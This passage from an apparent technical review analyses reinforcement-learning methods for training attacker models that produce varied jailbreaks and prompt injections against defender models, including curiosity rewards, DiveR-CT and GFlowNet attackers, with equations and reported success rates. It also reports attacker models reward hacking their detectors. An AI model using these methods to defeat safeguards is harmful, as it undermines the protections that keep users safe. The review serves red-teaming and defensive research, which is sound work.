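
Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, distinguish this problem from poor exploration and reward hacking, which often accompany it. In poor exploration, the attacker never tries the good prompts, but even an attacker that sampled all prompts evenly during training would have the same optimum. A perfect judge would prevent reward hacking, but it wouldn't change the optimum either. In their view, the objective is wrong for a language model because it treats a generator of varied text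 as a device for choosing one best action.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The attacker now maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)R(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

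$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(x) = \beta\,[\ln\pi^*(x) - \ln\pi_0(x) + \ln Z]$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the terms in $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker, and the second is largest only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the penalized problem has exactly one optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret the problem as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

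Suppose there are only three prompts. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The prompt with the highest reward is the one the reference model is least likely to write.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20% | 4% | 0.24 |
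| 0.1 | 2% | 30% | 68% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.001% | 2% | 98% | 0.89 |

At $\beta=0.5$ the attacker has barely moved from the reference, and at $\beta=0.05$ it has nearly collapsed. Only a fairly narrow range in between gives a useful mixture. The odds between two prompts show why:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(x')} = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(x')}\;e^{(R(x)-R(x'))/\beta}$$

The penalty weight divides the difference in reward inside an exponential, so halving $\beta$ squares the factor by which the reward changes the odds.

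The same calculation helps explain the sharp change in the 2022 experiment. Dividing that objective by $1-\alpha$ gives an effective $\beta$ of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, ignoring any rescaling of the rewards during training. The three settings then correspond to $\beta$ of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. With a reward of $-\ln(1-s)$, a question that always scores 0.99 gains a factor of $10^{1/\beta}$ over one that always scores 0.9. That factor is 32 at $\alpha=0.4$ and 215 at $\alpha=0.3$, so a modest change in the penalty can greatly change which questions dominate.

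Whether the KL penalty prevents mode collapse depends on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, over a finite set of actions, the optimal policy under the penalty gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. In the last row of the table, the first prompt has a probability of about one in 100,000, so a tester who drew a thousand attacks would probably never see it.

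*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards, the target distribution is itself concentrated. The equal-reward case follows from the odds. If two attacks work equally well and the reference model generates one a million times as often as the other, the optimum preserves that ratio at every value of $\beta$. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's variety among successful attacks but does not add to it.

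*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as opposing collapse without removing its cause, so someone has to tune it. Novelty rewards and GFlowNets, covered in later sections, change the objective instead.

### What the convergence theorems cover

These formulas describe where an attacker should end up if training finds the optimum. Researchers have proved that policy gradients without a penalty do find it in a much simpler setting, called tabular. The learner chooses from a finite list and has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each choice. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The learner also knows the exact gradient, which for a single choice of prompt is

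$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_x} = \pi(x)\,(R(x) - V)$$

Agarwal and colleagues showed that, in this setting, small enough steps bring the expected reward to its maximum. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reviews this result. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that after $t$ steps, the gap to the best reward is at most a constant divided by $t$.

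That constant can be enormous. The gradient contains the factor $\pi(x)$, so the logit of a rare prompt hardly changes, however good the prompt is. In the three-prompt example, the second prompt's logit initially grows about five times as fast as the third's. The expected reward climbs to almost 0.6 and stays there for several times as long as the climb took, until the policy shifts to the third prompt. Someone watching the reward curve could easily stop training on the plateau. For problems with many successive decisions, the 2023 review describes cases where the method needs exponential time or longer just to reduce the gap to a constant.

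The theorems also concern the reward alone and don't promise variety among the best prompts. Change the second prompt's reward to 0.9, so that it ties with the third. Their logits grow in proportion to their probabilities, which gives the second prompt a ninefold head start. For very small steps, the gradient equation implies that

$$e^{-\theta_3} - e^{-\theta_2} = \text{constant}$$

As the first prompt's probability approaches zero, $\theta_2$ grows without limit, so $e^{-\theta_2}$ tends to zero and $\theta_3$ approaches a finite value. The third prompt's probability therefore also tends to zero, although the prompt is as good as the second. By the time the first prompt has fallen from 90% to 7%, the second has risen from 9% to 92% and the third is still at 1%. With a very small KL penalty, the optimum would instead split the probability between the two successful prompts 90 to 10, the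 same ratio as in the reference distribution.

None of these theorems carries over to a language model. A table with one logit for each twenty-token prompt would need about 10<sup>94</sup> logits. A language model instead shares its weights across prompts, so making one attack more likely changes the probability of many others. The theory is incomplete even for learners whose logits are linear functions of a few features, a case studied in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025). Whether the standard method always reaches the best reward in that case remains unsolved, even if the rewards are an exact linear function of the same features.

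Real attackers don't know the exact gradient either. *Structure Matters* (2024) calls the assumption that they do standard for analysis but strong for practical use. Perez and colleagues trained with an effective batch of 16, and a prompt that isn't in the batch contributes nothing directly to the update. In the exact calculation, the third prompt's probability rises slightly at every step, even when it is only 1%, but a batch of 16 would miss that prompt 85% of the time. If the attacker has almost stopped writing it, training may never reach the end of the plateau. The scores are also noisy because they depend on sampled replies.

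The penalized objective has the same gap between theory and practice. It has a single peak as a function of the probabilities $\pi(x)$, but training adjusts the network's weights, and the objective is not guaranteed to have a single peak as a function of the weights.

### An argument for dropping the KL penalty

A strong defender makes the sampling problem worse because nearly every attack earns zero reward. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied this case with prompt injections. Their main defender was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The 4-billion-parameter attacker wrote 15 injections for each of 100 training tasks, over ten passes. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each injection succeeded.

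With ordinary GRPO, including a KL penalty, the average reward stayed near zero and the attacker's entropy $H(\pi)$, which measures how unpredictable its output is, collapsed. Their explanation is that the attacker overfits to its few successes and writes increasingly similar injections, so it stops exploring before it finds an approach that works widely.

To explain why the penalty didn't prevent this, Yin and colleagues split it into two parts:

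$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -H(\pi) - \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi_0(x)$$

Lowering the first part raises the entropy, which helps the search. The second part is the cross-entropy, and lowering it makes the attacker's text more like what the reference model would write. This is useful when a developer trains an assistant, because the reference behaves well. In red teaming, however, the reference is a general-purpose model that is unlikely to write effective attacks, so lowering the cross-entropy makes the attacker less likely to find them.

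Suppose all the successful attacks together have probability $q$ under the reference. Moving all of the attacker's probability onto them incurs a penalty of at least $\beta\ln(1/q)$, while the reward can rise by at most 1. If $q$ is $10^{-20}$, the minimum penalty is 2.3 at $\beta=0.05$, which exceeds any possible gain in reward. At $\beta=0.01$ it is 0.46, so the gain can exceed the penalty. The argument is therefore strongest when $\beta$ is large and successful attacks are very unlikely under the reference. It applies less to the 2022 experiment, because the reference had already trained on successful questions.

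Yin and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy. A constant bonus would be risky, because it amounts to a KL penalty relative to a uniform distribution over all strings, nearly all of which are gibberish. They therefore apply the bonus only while the entropy is below 0.5. Its weight also falls as the average reward $\bar r$ rises, from 0.01 when every attack fails to 0.001 when half succeed, and stays at 0.001 for higher success rates. Because the objective changes with the attacker's performance, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer gives the end point, and the paper doesn't prove convergence to another one.

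A second change increases the weight of rare successes. When $\bar r$ is below 0.5, the method multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + 4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}$$

If one injection in 15 succeeds, ordinary GRPO gives it a weight of about 3.7 and each failure about −0.27, so the success already weighs as much as the 14 failures together. Yin and colleagues say that without the multiplier, the many failures dilute the few successes. But the multiplier, about 4.5 in this case, raises the success's weight to 16.7, which makes it outweigh the failures.

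They measured the effect of both changes on 13 benchmarks, as the average success rate of a single injection against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes, no entropy bonus | 9% |
| Entropy bonus, no extra weight on successes | 57% |
| Both changes | 87% |

The entropy bonus clearly matters, and the two changes work much better together than the weighting does alone. The effect of the KL penalty is less clear, because no run removes only that penalty. The step from 5% to 57% both drops the penalty and adds the bonus, so the penalty may have done little harm. If the run in the second row also left out the penalty, as the full method does, its 9% suggests that removing the penalty achieves little without something else to maintain entropy. A run with both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus would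 help settle the question.

Ordinary GRPO also did much better against defenders that were easier to attack. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, a single injection succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and 46% against GPT-4o-mini, but only 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Training included a KL penalty in all four cases. The pattern fits the view that scarce rewards cause much of the trouble, though the penalty may add to it.

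Higher entropy during training doesn't show that the finished attacker uses many kinds of attack. Yin and colleagues report success rates but no measure of variety among the successful injections. They also instructed the attacker to use one general approach for every injection, so much of the variation the bonus preserved may lie within that approach.

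## Rewarding new attacks: curiosity-driven red teaming and its successors

An attacker can be unpredictable and still repeat itself. If it picks at random among the same five prompts, its entropy stays constant throughout training, but after a few rounds it finds nothing new. Hong and colleagues point out that neither the judge's score nor the KL penalty encourages new prompts. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, records every prompt from the training run and rewards the attacker for writing prompts that differ from them. The idea comes from reinforcement-learning research on exploration, where an agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

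### The curiosity objective

Let $M_t$ be the set of prompts that the attacker has written up to step $t$ of training. A new prompt $x$ then earns

$$R_t(x) = R(x) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \lambda_E\ln\pi(x) + \lambda_W W_t(x) + \lambda_C C_t(x) - \lambda_G G(x)$$

The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which pays more for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. The next two reward novelty in wording and in meaning:

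$$W_t(x) = -\sum_n \text{SelfBLEU}_{M_t}(x,n), \qquad C_t(x) = -\sum_{x' \in M_t}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the word sequences that SelfBLEU compares, and $\phi$ is a sentence-embedding model. The last term, $G(x)$, is a classifier's estimate of how much the prompt resembles gibberish. Hong and colleagues leave it out of their main formula, but Zhao and colleagues include it when they write out the same method. The term discourages random strings, which would otherwise be rewarded as novel because they differ from everything in the record.

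The entropy bonus repairs one weakness of the KL penalty, which preserves the reference model's preferences among equally good attacks. If the record stopped growing, so that the novelty terms stayed fixed, the best distribution would be

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\; e^{N(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

where $N(x)$ is the sum of the judge's score, the novelty terms and the gibberish penalty. With $\lambda_E$ equal to $\beta$, the exponent on $\pi_0$ is one half, so a million-to-one ratio between two attacks with the same $N$ shrinks to a thousand to one. That is a big improvement, though a tester would still rarely see the less likely attack. The novelty terms have to do the rest by lowering $N$ for the attack that the attacker keeps using.

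### More variety at the same success rate

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 attackers with PPO, with three runs per method. In one task, the attacker received the start of a film review and added a few words, a second GPT-2 model continued the text, and a hate-speech classifier scored the continuation. Curiosity-driven training had about the same success rate as ordinary reinforcement learning at every toxicity threshold, and its attacks were clearly more diverse in both wording and meaning.

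In the other task, the attacker wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, a version of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly. The curiosity-driven attacker again produced more varied prompts, and it also found more successful ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that toxic replies are harder to find in this setting, so better exploration also leads to more successes. All the models attacked in these experiments are weak by current standards.

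Another attacker earned a bonus for drawing varied replies from the defender, but its prompts were less varied than the curious attacker's. An attacker can earn this bonus without writing new prompts, because prompts it has already used many times may keep producing different replies.

The ablations, all on the film-review task, compare curiosity with simpler ways to increase diversity. A heavier KL penalty increased diversity but lowered success, and no tested weight matched curiosity on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 made ordinary reinforcement learning more varied, but less so than curiosity at 0.7. When the new terms were added one at a time, the entropy bonus slightly improved success and semantic diversity but did not change diversity of wording. The SelfBLEU reward improved both kinds of diversity, and all three terms together gave the most variety at a similar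 success rate.

These gains are partly to be expected, because the novelty rewards and the diversity scores use the same two kinds of similarity. Hong and colleagues also scored all the prompts from the training run, so their results give little evidence about the attacker's behavior at the end of training, which matters for judging convergence.

### A reward that changes as the attacker learns

The convergence theorems for policy gradients assume that each prompt has a fixed reward. In curiosity-driven red teaming, the reward depends on $M_t$, which grows with every prompt. At any moment some distribution of prompts has the highest expected reward, but the novelty terms lower that reward as the attacker moves towards the distribution.

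For example, suppose there are only two families of attack, scoring 0.9 and 0.6, and each use of a family lowers its later reward by 0.05. A greedy attacker, which always picks the family with the higher current reward, starts with the first. After six uses, that family's reward has fallen to 0.6, level with the second. From then on the attacker alternates, because using either family when they are level drops its reward below the other's.

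The attacker therefore never settles on one family, and its reward never levels off. After 30 attacks, 18 from the first family and 12 from the second, the rewards for both families have dropped to zero, and they keep falling. Only the split between the families converges. It approaches half and half regardless of the scores, because the first family stays about six uses ahead and that lead becomes a smaller share of the total as attacks accumulate.

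Suppose there is also a third family, made up of meaningless strings that always score zero. After those 30 attacks, it is as attractive as the other two, and the attacker starts using it for a third of its attempts. A gibberish penalty of 1 delays this until the seventieth attack but doesn't prevent it. Hong and colleagues warn that novelty can come to dominate the objective unless someone tunes its weight, and they suggest a training method that prioritizes the main reward.

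The outcome changes if the penalty depends on a family's share of past attacks instead of its number of uses. If the penalty equals that share, the two rewards are equal when the first family makes up 65% of the record and the second 35%, since $0.9-0.65$ and $0.6-0.35$ are both 0.25. The record converges to this stable mixture, which still favours the better attack. The greedy attacker never converges to the mixture, because it writes only one of the two attacks at each step.

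A limited memory has a similar effect. If the 0.05 penalty applies only to uses among the attacker's last ten attacks, the attacker settles into a pattern of roughly eight attacks from the first family and two from the second. It also returns to attacks it has already tried, because anything outside the window counts as new.

So a tester who uses a curiosity reward should keep the whole record rather than rely on the final attacker. A language-model attacker samples from a distribution and changes gradually, so it won't alternate as neatly as the greedy attacker, but its last checkpoint still reflects whatever was novel towards the end of training.

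### DiveR-CT: enough success, then variety

Zhao and colleagues identified a related weakness in the reward for new meanings, which they describe as an average over the whole record. Suppose the record holds 10,000 prompts and the attacker finds an outlier whose similarity to them averages 0.1. Repeating the outlier another 100 times raises its average similarity only to about 0.11, so the attacker can keep collecting nearly the full novelty reward for the same prompt.

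DiveR-CT compares each new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the record. Once the record holds 16 copies of the outlier, its nearest neighbours are all identical to it, so their average similarity is 1 and repeating it brings no more reward than repeating any other prompt. The SelfBLEU reward didn't need this change because it already uses the closest match to each word sequence.

The larger change concerns the judge's score. DiveR-CT no longer asks the attacker to maximize it. The attacker has to keep its average score $\bar s$ above a threshold $d$ and otherwise maximizes novelty, together with the KL and entropy terms. Calling these remaining terms $N$, the problem becomes

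$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[N(x)] + \lambda\,(\bar s - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the current weight of attack success. Training alternates between improving the attacker and moving $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers the expression. In its simplest form, with a step size $\eta$, the second move is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \bar s)\}$$

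With $d=0.7$ and $\eta=0.1$, an average score of 0.5 raises the multiplier by 0.02 at each update, so success gradually counts for more. If the average climbs to 0.8, the multiplier falls by 0.01 per update, which shifts weight toward novelty. A second multiplier adjusts the penalty on gibberish in the same way.

The constraint applies to the attacker's average score, not to each prompt. An attacker that scores 1 on 70% of its prompts and 0 on the rest meets a threshold of 0.7, as does one that always scores 0.7. This probably explains why the success rates in the table, which count replies scored above 0.5, are so close to the thresholds.

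The defender was a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues ran each method three times and tuned the weight of the judge's score in the curiosity method so that that method's success rate roughly matched DiveR-CT's. The spread across runs is shown after each success rate. The last column is a Vendi score, which grows with the effective number of distinct meanings in the set.

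| Method | Attack success | Diversity of wording | Average semantic distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without novelty | 88.5% ± 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 86.8% ± 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2% ± 2.8 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% ± 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
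| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4% ± 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% ± 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Adding novelty rewards produced most of the gain in variety. DiveR-CT improved on curiosity-driven red teaming by a smaller margin, most clearly in the Vendi scores and, at the highest success rate, in the variety of wording. At that success rate, the difference in average semantic distance is no larger than the spread between runs.

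DiveR-CT is most stable in its success rates. At the two lower thresholds, they varied by half a point or less, compared with three to six points for curiosity-driven red teaming. The novelty target still moves throughout training, so the attacker's distribution has no fixed end point, but the threshold gives the average score a fixed end point.

A fixed weight also transfers badly to other defenders. Against the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the curiosity attacker's success rate fell sharply at its default weight of 1.0. With a threshold of 0.6, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate and more variety than the curiosity attacker. One would expect this, because the multiplier keeps rising as long as a strong defender holds the average score down.

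The ablations test the two changes separately. Using all the earlier prompts instead of 16 neighbours raised the average semantic distance from 0.39 to 0.41 but lowered the other diversity scores. The average overstated the attacker's diversity because the attacker was trained on almost exactly what it measures. Using only the nearest neighbour lowered the Vendi score for meaning from 0.123 to 0.113. Turning the gibberish constraint back into a reward made very little difference.

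Zhao and colleagues also gave the curiosity attacker the 16-neighbour reward and kept its weight at 0.4. The attacker's success rate fell from 69% to 48%, which illustrates how changing one term upsets a hand-tuned balance. Its Vendi score was 0.102, compared with 0.083 for ordinary curiosity at a similar success rate and 0.128 for the full method, so both changes seem to contribute.

Less pressure on the judge's score should also reduce reward hacking. When a second classifier rescored the attacks, DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate than curiosity-driven red teaming at each of the three levels, and success rates fell most where the attackers had aimed for the highest scores. Zhao and colleagues then trained the defender to refuse the successful prompts from each method. Prompts from DiveR-CT produced the most robust defender, and those from reinforcement learning without novelty produced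 the least robust. The training had little effect on the defender's general ability.

### Showing the attacker its earlier attempts

The attacker's training target keeps shifting because the reward depends on a record of past attacks that is missing from the attacker's input. Beutel and colleagues add this record to the input. They also split the task into two steps, first generating varied goals and then finding attacks that achieve them.

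A language model writes the goals, either by extending a short list of examples or by summarizing requests from an existing dataset. Each goal comes with a criterion that another model can check with a yes-or-no question. The attacker receives the goal and a simple example attack, writes an attack, and receives feedback on whether it worked. It must then write a different attack for the same goal, with access to all its earlier attempts. During training, the attacker gets five attempts per goal.

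The reward is a product of four factors, so an attack can't make up for failing on one of them by excelling on the others:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{style}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ ties the first attempt to its goal by keeping it close to the example attack. $R_{\text{style}}$ applies from the second attempt onward and depends on the most similar earlier attempt. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalizes long prompts, because Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could inflate their diversity by adding arbitrary text.

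To compare style and not topic, they take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and find the directions that these vectors span. They subtract that part from each attack's embedding and compare what remains:

$$R_{\text{style}} = 1 - \max_{i<k}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_i),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(x_k)\big)$$

where $x_k$ is the current attempt and $x_i$ an earlier one.

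This design largely removes the theoretical problem, because the record starts empty for each goal and the reward for an attempt depends on things the attacker can see. In the example with two families, the attacker could converge on one fixed rule, such as writing the second kind of attack after six of the first, and its attacks would still vary. However, the reward is not entirely fixed, because the implementation rescales the style reward by the batch's mean and standard deviation. The same attempt therefore gets a lower reward when the attacker's other attempts are more varied.

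Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers for each method, each about the size of GPT-3.5, against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives results for unsafe replies, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Attack success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's score | 96% ± 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
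| Goals and example reward, single attempts | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, overall diversity reward | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style reward | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Curiosity-driven red teaming performed much worse in Beutel and colleagues' tests than in Hong and colleagues' work. This may be partly because Beutel and colleagues tested the finished attacker rather than the record of its training, and their version stored only the last ten batches. The 42-point spread in its success rate also makes the average nearly meaningless.

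The reported success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt attacker and 3% for those trained on several attempts. The success reward during training was the average of the moderation score and the goal score, so an attacker could earn half of it while ignoring the goal. Most of the reported variety is therefore in how attacks trigger the moderation classifier.

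An ablation with one run per setting supports this. The goal-specific score alone produced about as little diversity as ordinary reinforcement learning, while the example reward raised diversity substantially. Training on several attempts raised it further but slightly reduced success.

Goals worked better for prompt injection, where the goal-specific check was the only measure of success. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the trained ones between 32% and 42%. Overall diversity was about the same for every method. The style reward's advantage over single attempts (0.62 against 0.56) was smaller than the spread between runs. Beutel and colleagues report large variance and sensitivity to how they shaped the rewards.

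Past attacks can also narrow the search if the attacker copies them. In *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed their attacker its best earlier strategies. They found that it relied on a few of them, so they sometimes added one at random.

### Several attackers for a fixed set of behaviours

Another way to keep the attacker's target fixed is to decide in advance which kinds of attack count as different. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines a behaviour as a pair of a risk category and an attack style. The 14 categories come from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and most of the styles from Rainbow Teaming. The attacker's instructions name a behaviour, and the attacker's reward depends partly on producing it. A role-play attack therefore receives a lower reward when the instructions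 ask for slang, regardless of what the attacker wrote before.

The method trains several specialized attackers rather than a single model to cover every combination. They learn from a shared archive that, as in Rainbow Teaming, keeps strong examples for each cell of the grid. The archive still changes during training, which changes the examples the attackers learn from but not the definition of success.

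Wang and colleagues report that their method covered about 28% more behaviours than earlier trained attackers against a range of open and commercial defenders. Its QD-score, which combines attack quality with the number of cells filled, was about 26% higher. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since it trains directly for the grid that the score uses. As with Rainbow Teaming, a strategy outside the listed styles earns no credit.

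### A general-purpose attacker and an unstable diversity term

Padmakumar and colleagues also supply variety through the attacker's instructions, but they want an attacker that can handle goals absent from its training. They first trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker on one goal at a time, with rewards from detectors in garak, an open-source tool that tests for specific kinds of failure.

Training on a single goal usually raised the success rate, but it also led to reward hacking. Some attackers learned to repeat an example from their own instructions. When the goal was malicious software, the attacker learned to ask for a script with a vague security purpose. The detector checked only whether the reply contained code, so harmless scripts counted as successes.

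The main experiment combined many goals. For each one, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 different instructions for training with GRPO. Padmakumar and colleagues no longer found much reward hacking, and suggest that the detailed instructions and varied questions made it harder to exploit any one flaw.

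Training raised the attacker's success rate on the training goals from 34% to 85%. On new goals, scored by the garak detectors, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%. Another attacker, trained against a different defender, reached 38%. For some new goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined. Success on the training goals kept improving until the third pass, so a rising reward curve would not have revealed the decline.

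Reinforcement learning didn't make the attacks more diverse. The untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so there was no simple trade-off between success and diversity.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a diversity term with the same weight as the reward for success. It rewarded the attacker for moving away from reference attacks that the untrained model had written. In a one-pass run with Qwen3-8B as both defender and judge, success on the training goals fell slightly, but success on new goals rose and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In a three-pass run with Gemma 3 12B as defender and judge, training collapsed and success on the training goals became extremely low. These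 settings had worked best without the diversity term.

A changing reward can't explain this collapse, because the set of reference attacks stayed fixed. The term rewards new attacks for differing from the reference attacks but doesn't require them to differ from each other. An attacker could earn the full bonus by writing the same unusual prompt every time, so the objective itself allows mode collapse.

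The relative size of the rewards may have contributed to the collapse. The appendix lists −0.2 for a badly formatted output, 0 for a failed attack and 0.2 for a successful one, although elsewhere the paper gives 1.0 for success under the same best settings. If 0.2 is right, lowering the average similarity to the reference attacks by 0.2 raised the reward as much as making an attack succeed. That can't be the whole explanation, since the appendix lists the same values for the run that went well. Padmakumar and colleagues call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might fix it. They ran each setting only once, so we can't tell from these results how often the diversity term helps or ruins a run.

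## Sampling attacks in proportion to reward: GFlowNet attackers

Novelty rewards prevent collapse by adding terms to an objective that otherwise favours it, and the results depend heavily on the form and weight of those terms. A GFlowNet attacker does not need such terms because it is trained to generate each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so the target distribution already includes varied prompts. If the defender is frozen, this distribution stays fixed throughout training.

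### From the best prompt to every prompt

Let $Z$ be the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The target distribution is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x)$$

If only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, then $Z$ is 1.6 and the attacker should write them 56%, 38% and 6% of the time. An attacker that maximizes reward would write only the first.

To turn this target into a training loss, take logarithms. At the target, $\ln Z + \ln\pi(x) - \ln R(x)$ is zero for every prompt. Nobody knows $Z$, so the trajectory balance loss replaces it with a trainable number $Z_\theta$ and squares whatever is left over:

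$$L_{\text{TB}}(x) = \big(\ln Z_\theta + \ln\pi_\theta(x) - \ln R(x)\big)^2$$

*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced this loss for objects that a model builds step by step, such as molecules. It compares probability to water flowing from an empty start, through partly built objects, to finished ones. A trajectory is one path from the start to a finished object. Several paths can lead to the same molecule, so the general loss has an extra term to account for them. A prompt written from left to right has only one path, so the term disappears.

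If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z_\theta$ for every prompt. Because the probabilities sum to 1, $Z_\theta$ must equal the true $Z$, and the attacker samples exactly from the target distribution. The argument requires every reward to be positive, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The equation has to hold for each prompt regardless of its source, so training can reuse old prompts or draw new ones at a higher temperature. The basic policy gradient, by contrast, averages over prompts from the current attacker. Whitammer and colleagues tested the loss on peptides, short proteins that can kill microbes. The best 100 peptides from the GFlowNet had slightly higher predicted activity than those from two reinforcement-learning methods, and more than twice the variety.

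### Keeping gibberish out of the target

The judge's score alone is a poor reward for an attacker that samples prompts in proportion to reward. Nearly all of the 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-token prompts are meaningless. If the judge gives each of them a score of 0.2, their combined reward far exceeds that of the real attacks, and an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would write almost nothing but gibberish. Kwon and colleagues' runs without a readability constraint may have failed because most of the total reward lay in gibberish, which is a simpler explanation than the local minima they blame.

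Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, avoid this by multiplying in the probability that a reference model $\pi_0$ gives to the prompt:

$$R_{\text{Lee}}(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y[\ln s(x,y)]\Big)\;\pi_0(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 1. The first factor raises the judge's typical score to the tenth power, so a prompt that always scores 0.9 counts 58 times as much as an equally natural one that always scores 0.6. The second factor limits how much gibberish can contribute. The probabilities $\pi_0(x)$ sum to 1, so all the meaningless strings with a score of 0.2 together contribute at most $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million.

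With these settings, the target is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty derived earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and the average log score in place of the score. The connection is general. Whitammer and colleagues prove that training with trajectory balance on the attacker's own samples is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence, which for text is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \ln Z - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\ln R(x)] - H(\pi)$$

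A GFlowNet attacker thus maximizes the expected log reward plus its own entropy $H(\pi)$. Lee and colleagues also note that on sequences a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. It therefore has the same kind of optimum as a penalized policy gradient, and the practical differences come from the choice of reward and from learning on stored prompts.

The choice of reward matters a great deal. The table returns to the three prompts, with the same reference probabilities as before.

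| Target | Score 0.9, reference 1% | Score 0.6, reference 9% | Score 0.1, reference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty of 0.1 on the score | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Lee and colleagues' reward | 86.5% | 13.5% | below 0.001% |
| In proportion to the score | 56% | 38% | 6% |

Of the three targets that give every prompt some probability, only the last does not depend on the reference model. It gives two equally successful attacks the same probability, even if one is much more likely under the reference model.

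### A second stage of training for hardened defenders

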